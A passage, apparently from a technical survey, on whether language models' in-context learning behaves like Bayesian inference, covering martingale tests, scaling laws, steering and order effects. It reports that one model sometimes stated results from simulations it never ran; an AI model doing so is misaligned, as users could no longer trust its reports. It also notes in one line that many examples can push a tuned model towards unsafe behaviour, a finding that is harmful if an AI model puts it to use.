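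GINC also reproduced GPT-3's sensitivity to the order of examples. In each of ten sets of four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points across the 24 possible orders. Even an exact Bayesian predictor could show some order effects here, because the hidden chain links neighboring examples. The experiment didn't measure the network's distance from the exact posterior predictive, so it doesn't show how much of the variation was the network's own error.

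The second oddity is that a model can do better with no examples than with a few. In a version with 12 concepts and much more predictable transitions, accuracy dropped when the first examples appeared and could recover as more followed. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unnatural structure of the prompt interferes with prediction at first.

### Equal loss, unequal in-context learning

Larger transformers learned better in context even when their pretraining loss was no lower. The table shows results for a vocabulary of 50 and prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each. It includes 95% intervals for accuracy.

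| Network | Parameters | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues stress the step from 12 to 16 layers, where accuracy rises from 81% to 85% at the same loss. This is weak evidence on its own because the intervals overlap and, with a vocabulary of 150, the two networks are practically equal (98.4% and 98.1%). The LSTM is a clearer case because it is the smallest network and has a slightly higher loss than the two larger transformers, yet is far more accurate in context. They suggest that the LSTM's design may suit hidden Markov data.

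The theory cannot explain any of these differences, and Xie and colleagues leave them as an open question. If networks fit the pretraining distribution exactly, they all make the same predictions, regardless of size or architecture. Real networks fit it only approximately, and errors on such improbable prompts hardly affect the pretraining loss, so two networks with equal losses can still make very different predictions on these prompts.

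*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found the same pattern more widely. Among language models with nearly the same, close to optimal pretraining loss, larger models and those trained for longer did better on downstream tasks. The paper attributes this to implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to favor some solutions over others with equally low loss.

The same gap leaves room for behavior that is not Bayesian at all. The University of Cambridge talk abstract *LLMs, Implicit Bayesian inference and compositional Generalization* argues that pretraining only weakly constrains a model on prompts unlike its training data. It describes small experiments with formal-language rules in which transformers solved harder tasks than those in training, even where the Bayesian posterior is undefined. A posterior is undefined when the prompt has probability zero under every task in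 the prior, because Bayes' rule then divides by zero. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title for compositional tasks like these. Xie and colleagues avoid an undefined posterior by assuming that θ\* gives every transition some probability.

### Attention as Bayesian model averaging

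Zhang and colleagues replace the hidden Markov model with something more general. In their model, a hidden concept z determines how each output rₜ depends on its input, through any function with random noise, and the inputs can have any distribution. They measure performance by *regret*, the average log probability lost per example compared with the best single concept in hindsight:

$$\text{regret}_t = \frac{1}{t}\left[\max_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(r_i \mid \text{prompt}_{i-1}, z) - \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \hat p(r_i)\right]$$

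Here p̂ is the network's forecast. For a perfectly pretrained network, the regret is at most log(1/p(z\*))/t, where z\* is the best concept. This is because a mixture gives any series of outputs at least p(z\*) times the probability that z\* gives it, so its total log loss exceeds that of z\* by at most log(1/p(z\*)). For N equally likely concepts, this bound on the total is log N, the same as in the previous section.

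The bound compares the predictor with the best concept in the prior, which may still predict badly. For example, on the half-red urn from the first section, the two-urn predictor has very low regret even though its forecast is wrong.

The group then shows how attention could do the averaging. In a simple case, each output is a linear function of its input's features plus Gaussian noise, and the unknown coefficients have a Gaussian prior. For a new input q, the Bayesian forecast is

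$$V^\top \left(K + \lambda I\right)^{-1} k(q),$$

where V holds the earlier outputs, K the similarities among the earlier inputs, k(q) their similarities to q, and λ is a constant. This is a form of ridge regression. Standard attention also averages the earlier outputs according to how similar their inputs are to q, but it only rescales these weights to sum to one. The inverse matrix in the Bayesian formula does more, since it also corrects for similarity among the earlier inputs, so that ten near-copies of one example don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

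Zhang and colleagues prove that the two formulas agree, up to a constant factor, as the prompt becomes infinitely long. The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that their vectors all have length one. It shows that attention can approximate Bayesian averaging in long prompts, but many prompts contain only a handful of examples. It also doesn't show that trained networks use attention this way.

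Unlike Xie and colleagues, the group also covers networks with imperfect pretraining. The regret bound then has a second term, proportional to the pretraining error multiplied by a constant κ. The error shrinks with deeper networks and more training tokens. κ is an upper bound on how many times more probable any prompt is in use than in the pretraining data. The improbable joins can make this ratio very large. If a prompt is a billion times likelier in use, κ is at least a billion, and the guarantee is weak unless the pretraining error is tiny.

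### Task retrieval and task learning

In GINC, the network could only find concepts it already had. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) uses a richer prior, under which a single Bayesian predictor can both retrieve a known task and learn a new one. The tasks are linear regressions. The simplest version of this setting draws all coefficients from one bell curve, but Lin and Lee use a mixture of several. Each bell curve represents a group of similar tasks, with its own typical coefficients and inputs.

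After k examples, the posterior is again a mixture of bell curves, and Lin and Lee derive an exact formula for it. The examples change the prior in two ways. *Re-weighting* changes the probability of each group, and *shifting* moves the center of each group towards the coefficients that fit the examples. The forecast uses the average of the shifted centers, weighted by the new probabilities. For a single coefficient, the center wₘ of group m moves to

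$$\tilde w_m = \frac{w_m + \delta \sum_i x_i y_i}{1 + \delta \sum_i x_i^2},$$

where δ is the variance of coefficients within a group divided by the variance of the label noise. If δ is small, the centers move slowly.

In one example, the prior has two equally likely groups, with slopes around +1 and −1. The slopes within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so δ is 0.01. The true slope is 0.2, which is far from both centers. For simplicity, every input is 1 and every label is exactly 0.2.

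| Examples | Probability of the +1 group | Its center | Forecast slope | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

In the retrieval phase, over the first ten examples, the predictor settles on the nearer group, and that group's center hardly moves. In the later learning phase, the center moves towards the true slope. The predictor uses the same prior and rule throughout.

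The error first rises and then falls, a pattern Lin and Lee call *early ascent*. They prove that it occurs if the groups are tight enough and the group that the examples first favor gives a larger error than the forecast without examples. Early ascent is another possible explanation for why a model sometimes does better with no examples than with a few. On LAMBADA, GPT-3 had an accuracy of 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues attribute such dips to the distracting format of the prompt, while Lin and Lee attribute them to the model retrieving a wrong task.

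Lin and Lee illustrate this with GPT-3.5. Their prompt contained an English question about the color of an apple, its Korean translation, and then an English question about the color of a banana. The model should have translated the second question, but it replied in Korean that bananas are yellow. The input had triggered question answering, a much more common task. This is only one prompt, and it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

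### Prompts with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that randomly labeling the examples in a prompt had surprisingly little effect, although wrong examples should mislead a model that infers its task from them. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, using 16 examples per prompt. Replacing every correct label with a random one, so that a positive review might be marked "negative", lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, and performance was still better than with no examples.

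Other parts of the prompt mattered more. In most of the setups tested, replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points. With the standard scoring method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. When the prompt listed only inputs or only labels, with no pairing, the models did about as well as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that under a strict definition of learning, the models "do not learn new tasks at test time."

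Xie's theory can accommodate this finding. A post by the Stanford AI Lab argues that the inputs, the set of labels, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels all provide evidence about the concept, and that random labels remove only the evidence from the pairing. Once the model has identified "movie review sentiment", it can use the link between reviews and labels that it learned in pretraining. In the distinguishability condition, the label contributes only one of the k divergence terms. However, the theory doesn't predict how large the drop should be, so a larger drop would also have been consistent with it.

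Zhang and colleagues prove a more definite result, that the harm from wrong labels disappears as examples accumulate. They assume that every token has probability at least c₀ in every context, so one wrong label can shift the odds against the true concept by a factor of at most 1/c₀. If each example separates the true concept from every rival by more than 2 log(1/c₀), the rest of the evidence outweighs the wrong labels. This condition is demanding because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, c₀ can be at most 1/50,000, so each example would have to provide more than 31 bits. The condition also fails for the most obvious rival, a concept with the same reviews and swapped labels. The two concepts differ in only one token per example, so the divergence between them is at most log(1/c₀), half of what the theorem requires.

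Lin and Lee predict the opposite for long prompts. In their model, a few examples with biased or random labels can still help, because the inputs help identify the right group of tasks. With more examples, the center of the group shifts to fit the bad labels and the error rises again. They call this *bounded efficacy*. Both theories describe a single Bayesian predictor, but they disagree because Lin and Lee's prior gives some probability to every linear rule, including the one that the bad labels follow.

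The evidence favors Lin and Lee. Min and colleagues had tested at most 32 examples. When Lin and Lee used more, with models that accept longer prompts, error began to rise much earlier with random labels than with correct ones. They also gave GPT-4 examples of an altered form of addition, and it first retrieved ordinary addition and then learned the new rule. Its error rate measured against ordinary addition fell from 75.0% with no examples to 33.9% with two, then rose to 85.1% with sixteen. Measured against the altered rule, its error rate fell from 100% to 16.8%.

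*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) had already reported that insensitivity to labels was not consistent across experimental settings. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked at the probabilities of the labels as well as accuracy, for every prompt length that fitted into the models. Wherever a model could do the task with correct labels, random labels almost always made its forecasts significantly worse. They suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

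- Accuracy can stay the same while the probability of the correct label falls.
- Sixteen examples are too few for the full effect.
- Larger models react more strongly, and only one of the models tested had more than 20 billion parameters.
- On some tasks, performance may have been close to guessing even with correct labels.

Kossen and colleagues also tested a task that could not have been in any model's pretraining data: identifying which of two of the paper's co-authors had written a private message. All but one of the models did better than chance, so those models had learned something new from the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with a prior over a short list of known concepts. The Stanford post suggests addressing this by treating a concept as a combination of several hidden variables, so that a model can infer combinations it has never seen.

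Reversed labels are a harder test because they contradict what the model learned in pretraining. If the prior gives the reversed task any probability, consistent examples should eventually make the model as confident in it as in the normal task. In Kossen's experiments, models did learn to predict reversed labels better than chance, but their confidence leveled off well below what they reached with normal labels. A Bayesian predictor would behave this way if its prior included only a noisy version of the reversed task. Alternatively, the models' predictions may not be Bayesian, or the prompts may have been too short, though Kossen and colleagues consider it unlikely that more examples would close the gap.

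Results on model size are mixed. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that models become able to follow reversed labels, despite what they learned in pretraining, as they get larger. But the GPT-3 models it covers fell only to chance accuracy against the original labels, while following the reversed labels perfectly would have given 0%. The paper also claims that small models don't change their predictions at all, which Kossen and colleagues dispute based on their own results. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the reversed labels in 51.6% and 52.6% of cases on two sets of movie reviews, about the same as guessing.

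If language models have a prior over tasks, training after pretraining also shapes it. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, weakened models' ability to follow reversed labels. Further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored this ability, even though that training included no reversed labels.

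Kossen and colleagues also switched between normal and reversed labels partway through a prompt. After equal numbers of examples of each, the models favored whichever rule had come last. A Bayesian predictor that treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, would make the same forecast whichever rule came last. Other priors allow order to matter, for example by letting the task change midway, so this result doesn't rule out every single-predictor account. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) examine the exchangeable case directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using a condition that any Bayesian predictor of such data must satisfy.

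## Do large language models predict like one Bayesian?

Nobody knows the prior of a large language model, so researchers can't compute its exact posterior predictive and compare it with the model's forecasts. Instead, they have looked for patterns that a Bayesian predictor should show whatever its prior. Some study the learning curve, which tracks how the probability of the correct answer rises with the number of examples. Others test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another.

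### The shape of the learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this curve. They assume a fixed set of tasks, where task m has prior probability ρₘ and gives each example in the prompt probability Pₘ. To keep the formula simple, they treat all n examples as identical. The prompt then has probability Pₘⁿ under task m, and the posterior predictive for one more example is

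$$p(\text{next example} \mid n \text{ examples}) = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}}.$$

Suppose the true task has a prior of 0.01 and gives each example probability 0.9, while the other tasks share the remaining 0.99 and give each example probability 0.3. A Bayesian predictor gives the next example probability 0.31 after no examples, 0.35 after two, 0.73 after five and 0.90 after ten. Each example triples the odds of the true task, so making its prior 100 times smaller would delay the rise by only about four examples.

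To fit real models, Arora and colleagues grouped all the wrong tasks together. They also multiplied n by a constant K, because an example contains several tokens and may provide more or less than one step of evidence. They compared the resulting law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. They first tested transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues, and then seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives each law's typical error as a fraction of the average probability it had to predict.

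| Law | GINC, whole curve | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |

All four laws fit the full GINC curves about equally well, but the Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. Its fitted values also made sense, since the priors were roughly equal for the five concepts, as in the training data, and K was larger for longer examples. On the real models, the logistic curve fit best, but most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore "do not claim to have proven that LLMs are Bayesian learners."

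The Bayesian law is still useful because its parameters can be interpreted. The team fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model had a lower prior for unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples its posterior for them still approached certainty, much as in the calculation above. However, further training can change more than the prior. On GINC, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed the probabilities within each task, and all four laws then fit worse.

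### Prompting and steering as changes to one posterior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues extend the Bayesian account to activation steering, a second way of controlling a model, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026). Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to a network's internal activity as it processes a prompt. The researchers made each vector by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting the average activity on one set from the average on the other.

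Their theory has only two hypotheses, that the model should answer as a certain persona or that it should not. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum, since the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. Examples in the prompt add to the likelihood ratio. Steering, they argue, adds to the prior odds. If a network represents a concept as a direction in its activity, a step of size m in that direction shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. With N examples this gives

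$$\log \text{odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where b is the log prior odds without steering, a is the strength of the steering vector, and γ and α describe how evidence accumulates. The persona becomes the likelier hypothesis when the sum passes zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For instance, with b = −5, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch comes after 25 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds moves the switch to 9 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 moves it to 49.

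The team tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, such as narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a certain statement, and the answer matching the persona was "yes" for half of them. Prompts contained up to 128 examples. The team fitted the formula's four constants at some steering strengths, then used it to predict the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.98 for the probabilities and was 0.97 for the switching points. The formula also worked on a task with reassigned sentiment labels.

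This is good evidence that examples and steering add up on the log-odds scale, at least for moderate steering. But the formula is also an ordinary logistic regression on m and N^(1−α), so a good fit doesn't show that Bayes' rule is the reason. The exponent is also a difficulty, because under Bayes' rule independent examples of equal strength add equal amounts of evidence, which would make α zero. The team included α because earlier work had found that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. A Bayesian who expected the examples to be correlated might also discount later ones, but the discount in the formula isn't derived from such a belief.

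The fits describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can differ from them. Steering had no clear effect on one model, phi-4-mini-instruct, and very large steering vectors broke the pattern in the models where steering worked.

### Averaging over hypotheses or choosing one

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, had earlier looked for Bayesian behavior in GPT-3.5. They gave it coin flips that followed a simple pattern, such as heads, tails, tails repeated, and varied the number of flips. The model continued short sequences with flips that looked random, but switched sharply to repeating the pattern when the sequences got longer. When they asked it directly whether the flips came from a random process, its answer changed just as abruptly.

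They consider two Bayesian explanations. In *model averaging*, the forecast is the posterior predictive. In *model selection*, the forecast uses only the most probable hypothesis, so it jumps when a different hypothesis becomes the most probable. They take the sharp switch as evidence for selection, because averaging should produce a more gradual change.

But predictions made by averaging over hypotheses can also change quickly. A fixed pattern gives each matching flip probability 1, and a fair coin gives it 1/2, so each matching flip doubles the odds in favor of the pattern. The posterior probability of the pattern goes from 10% to 90% in about six flips. An S-shaped curve therefore fits both explanations unless it rises clearly faster than this. The distinction matters for the single-predictor account because a model that uses only its leading hypothesis does not produce the posterior predictive.

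### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Learning curves are a weak test because many formulas produce the same shape. Falck and colleagues instead tested a condition that doesn't require fitting a curve. It applies to *exchangeable* data, such as draws from an urn with replacement, whose joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Laplace's rule gives red-red-blue a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 and red-blue-red a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, both of which equal 1/12.

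Bayesian models of such draws have the form

$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

Changing the order of the draws only changes the order of the factors, so every model of this form is exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse, that if a predictor's probabilities are exchangeable for sequences of every length, then under mild conditions they are a mixture of this form for some prior p(θ). Such a predictor therefore predicts as if it were doing Bayesian inference about a hidden θ.

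Exchangeability has a consequence that researchers can test. After n draws, the next draw and the k-th draw from now must have the same forecast, since swapping the two positions changes nothing. Forecasting the later draw means filling in the draws between from the model's own predictions and averaging over the possibilities. This gives the *martingale property*:

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_{1:n}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_{1:n}, Z_{n+1}, \dots, Z_{n+k-1})\bigr]$$

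The second equality holds for any model that predicts one item at a time. Only the first needs exchangeability.

After two reds, Laplace's rule forecasts red with probability 0.75. If the predictor simulates a third draw, it is red with probability 0.75, which would raise the forecast to 0.80, and blue with probability 0.25, which would lower it to 0.60. The average is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, the same as before. Suppose another predictor updates too strongly, so that its forecast would be 0.90 after a simulated red and 0.50 after a simulated blue. The average is then 0.80, so its forecast of red rises on average without any new data. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

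They illustrate why this matters with a trial of a headache drug in 100 patients. Halfway through, the company asks a language model to predict the remaining 50 outcomes to decide whether to continue the trial. The order of the patients carries no information, but if the model's forecasts drift as it fills in outcomes, its conclusion can depend on which patient it fills in first.

The property also separates uncertainty about θ from the randomness of the draws, which would remain even if θ were known. If the property holds, the forecasts in an endless continuation converge to a limit, which plays the role of θ. Different continuations reach different limits, and the spread of those limits measures the model's remaining uncertainty about θ.

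### The tests of 2024

Falck and colleagues had each model continue a list of observations many times and computed three statistics from the continuations:

- The first compares the average of early generated values with that of later ones, which should be equal. For numbers on a continuous scale, it also compares their squares.
- The second multiplies each generated value by the next one and by a later one. The two products should be equal on average, since a value should be no more closely related to its neighbor than to a distant value.
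- The third measures how widely estimates of θ vary between continuations. This spread should shrink as the model receives more data, by about half for four times as many observations.

For the first two, they calculated the range in which a reference Bayesian predictor's results would fall 95% of the time. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

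| Data | Observations given | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with 30%, 50% or 70% ones | 50 | 25 | Most models within the range, GPT-4 the main exception |
| The same coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent deviations |
| Bell-curve numbers centered on −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear deviations in all models tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Deviations in both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

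The patient data were written in words. Half the patients had the symptom, and the disease affected 70% of patients with the symptom and 30% of those without it.

The third statistic was computed on fair coin flips with short continuations, where the models had mostly passed the other two tests. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident with little data. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. In the coin tests, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain this. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in large language models is Bayesian.

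### What a failed test rules out

The hypothesis would still fail with a different prior over the coin's bias, because with 50 or more observations most reasonable priors lead to almost the same posterior. But the reference predictor also assumes that every flip comes from one fixed coin, and ordinary training text gives little support for that assumption. Lists on web pages contain patterns, change subject and end, and people who make up coin flips tend to avoid long runs.

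Suppose a Bayesian predictor is sure, after 50 flips, that a coin lands heads 30% of the time, but believes that before each new flip there is a 1% chance of someone permanently replacing it with a fair coin. Its forecast of heads is about 0.30 for the next flip, 0.34 for the 25th and 0.43 for the 100th. This predictor applies Bayes' rule perfectly but fails the martingale test, more clearly on long continuations. The language models showed a similar pattern on coin flips, although this doesn't prove that they failed for the same reason.

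Order also matters in the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues, so even an exact Bayesian predictor of their documents could fail this test. The results are therefore evidence against the claim that a language model treats a list of independent observations as exchangeable, but not against every Bayesian account of its predictions.

If this defense can explain any drift by a hidden belief about order, the Bayesian account no longer predicts anything about such lists. Its supporters would have to specify in advance which belief about order they attribute to the model, and then test for it. The drift also remains a practical problem in the drug trial, where the patients' order is known to be meaningless.

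Falck and colleagues also point out that longer tests give a model more chances to err. If a model has a small chance p of deviating from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 1%, this is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. In early experiments, they often saw poor approximations on long continuations, so they kept most tests short and removed outliers. The failures on 100 coin flips are thus weaker evidence than the failures on 40 patients or 50 bell-curve numbers, where errors had fewer steps to build up.

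### How much order effects cost

The martingale test shows whether a deviation is larger than chance, but not how much worse it makes the forecasts. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure this in log loss. For exchangeable data, they divide the expected extra loss over the exact Bayesian predictor, which is again a KL divergence, into two parts:

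$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q^g)}_{\text{loss with one order}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q)}_{\text{loss after averaging orders}} + \underbrace{J}_{\text{cost of using one order}}$$

Here b is the Bayesian forecast, q^g is the model's forecast when it receives the examples in order g, and q̄ is its average forecast over the orders. J is never negative, and it is zero if every order gives the same forecast.

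After 256 coin flips, the extra loss on the next flip was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures were calculated after mixing 1% of a uniform forecast into the model's own. Averaging over different orders of the same flips reduced the extra loss to about 0.002 bits for the 7B model and 0.001 bits for the 14B model, so most of it came from the order of the flips.

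The smaller model's gap of 0.02 bits is tiny compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair flip, but it is several times an ideal Bayesian's loss. After seeing 256 flips, an ideal Bayesian loses only about 0.003 bits on the next flip from not knowing the coin's exact bias.

A match after 256 flips also can't show that a model is specifically Bayesian, because a predictor that uses the observed frequency of heads gives almost the same forecast by then. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with both predictors on short prompts. After four flips, the models' averaged forecasts were closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the observed frequency, by 0.13 bits for the smaller model and 0.15 for the larger. One reason is that observed frequencies give zero probability to any outcome that hasn't happened yet. The test couldn't clearly distinguish the models from Laplace's rule,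 which is itself Bayesian.

The order effects seem to come largely from *positional encodings*, which give a transformer each token's position in the text. Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example in Qwen2.5-7B, changing nothing else. The variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, while the log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In a control task where the first example carried special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A model that ignored position would therefore do badly on prompts where order matters.

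They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips. Without positional encodings, the order of the flips made no difference beyond rounding error. This result partly follows from the design, because these networks ignore order unless an encoding is present. Standard language models process text from left to right, which can itself introduce order effects.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, found related effects in training. A consistent probability distribution gives a text the same total probability whatever the order in which its tokens are predicted. The team trained separate GPT-2 models on scientific text in forward, backward and arbitrary orders. The forward and backward models largely agreed, but the models trained on arbitrary orders differed strongly from both. The team traced the differences to attention, which favored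 certain positions and nearby tokens.

A model can ignore the order of its examples and still not be Bayesian. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) shows that a common way of restricting attention makes forecasts independent of the order of earlier examples but does not guarantee the martingale property. For example, suppose a predictor squares the numbers of reds and blues before applying Laplace's rule. Its forecast depends only on the counts, so order has no effect. After two reds, it forecasts red with probability 5/6, or about 0.83. After one more draw sampled from that forecast, its average forecast is 0.88, but the martingale property requires the average to stay at 5/6.

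The small extra loss that Chlon and colleagues found doesn't settle the martingale question either. They scored predictions of the next symbol after data they had supplied, whereas Falck and colleagues fed the models their own predictions, so small errors could accumulate. The extra loss also varies between models in more realistic tasks. When a prompt contained several pieces of evidence for answering a factual question, averaging over their order reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

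### Tests on newer models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the martingale test on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B using multiple-choice questions. They instructed each model to answer the same question again and again, with its earlier answers left in the prompt. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could read the forecast directly from the model's output probabilities instead of estimating it from samples.

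In Kim and colleagues' illustration with Llama, the average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then became stable. In Falck's coin experiments, by contrast, failures were more frequent on longer continuations. But Falck's models began with 50 observations, while Kim's began with none. Kim and colleagues also point out that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

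Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently reduced the early drift, as did extra training that pushed early forecasts towards later ones. Neither result shows that the models had a coherent belief from the start. Without the initial answers, Llama's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions was 50%, compared with 78% when the team asked each question once, so the forecast can settle on something much worse than the model's ordinary answer. Five initial answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a model that always repeats its first answer passes the martingale test perfectly.

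Other studies prompt models for probabilities and check how these change when the models receive evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models update more consistently with Bayes' rule.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested more recent models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In one task, a model had to identify one of eight invented proteins from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed for an exact answer. Without written reasoning, the models updated poorly and ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, and the largest Gemma model matched the Bayesian's performance.

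A harder version had no exact formula, so the answer required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but without a way to run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

These successes concern a different ability from the one the single-predictor account describes. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and calculates the answer is using Bayesian inference as a method, but its next-token forecasts need not be the posterior predictive of any simple Bayesian model. Consistency also depended on whether the questions were in the same conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked three models for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When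 they asked within one conversation, this fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma.

### Recovering a transformer's implied beliefs

Comparing average predictions can miss differences between beliefs. Suppose a regression task has two unknown coefficients, and the only example has input (1, 1) and output 1, so the coefficients add up to about 1. A bell-curve prior leads to a posterior centered on (0.5, 0.5). A prior that favors coefficients of zero can lead to a posterior with the same average but with most of its probability near (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the new input (1, −1), both predictors give an average prediction of zero, although the second puts most of its probability on outputs near 1 and −1.

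Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, try to recover a transformer's beliefs from its predictions. They call a transformer "Bayes-filtered" if it is trained, as in the meta-learning section, on sequences from randomly drawn hidden tasks. Their method is *predictive Monte Carlo*, a statistical technique that needs only the model's next-token forecasts. The transformer generates a long continuation of a prompt, and they estimate the task from the completed sequence. Estimates from many repetitions form a sample from the model's implied posterior, or from its implied prior if the prompt is empty.

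For a coin, the estimate is the share of ones. The team trained a transformer on coins with every bias equally likely, then gave it a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. The estimates closely followed the exact posterior, which is centered on about 0.18. With an empty prompt, the estimates were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like the training prior. The transformer appears to have learned both the right prior and how to update it correctly.

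The researchers then used tasks based on urns, linear regression, and *Markov chains*, in which the next symbol depends on the current one. Order matters in a Markov chain, but a theorem similar to de Finetti's still applies. A sequence is a mixture of Markov chains if every symbol keeps recurring and the sequence's probability depends only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other symbol. A Bayesian predictor for such data gives different forecasts for the next symbol and a later one, so it would fail the basic martingale test.

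When the transformers were trained on only four or eight tasks, the recovered priors matched the lists of those tasks. On prompts from those tasks, the recovered posteriors also matched the memorizing predictor, though less clearly for Markov chains. For urns, the method showed a shift towards the generalizing predictor as the number of training tasks grew, which comparing forecasts at the same prompt length did not show.

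On new regression tasks, however, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that either the transformer's actual posterior differs from both on unfamiliar prompts, or the method does not work there. Predictive Monte Carlo requires the model's own continuations to become exchangeable in the long run, or to meet the equivalent condition for Markov chains. A transformer that only approximates the Bayesian predictor might not meet this condition, and the team could not verify it.

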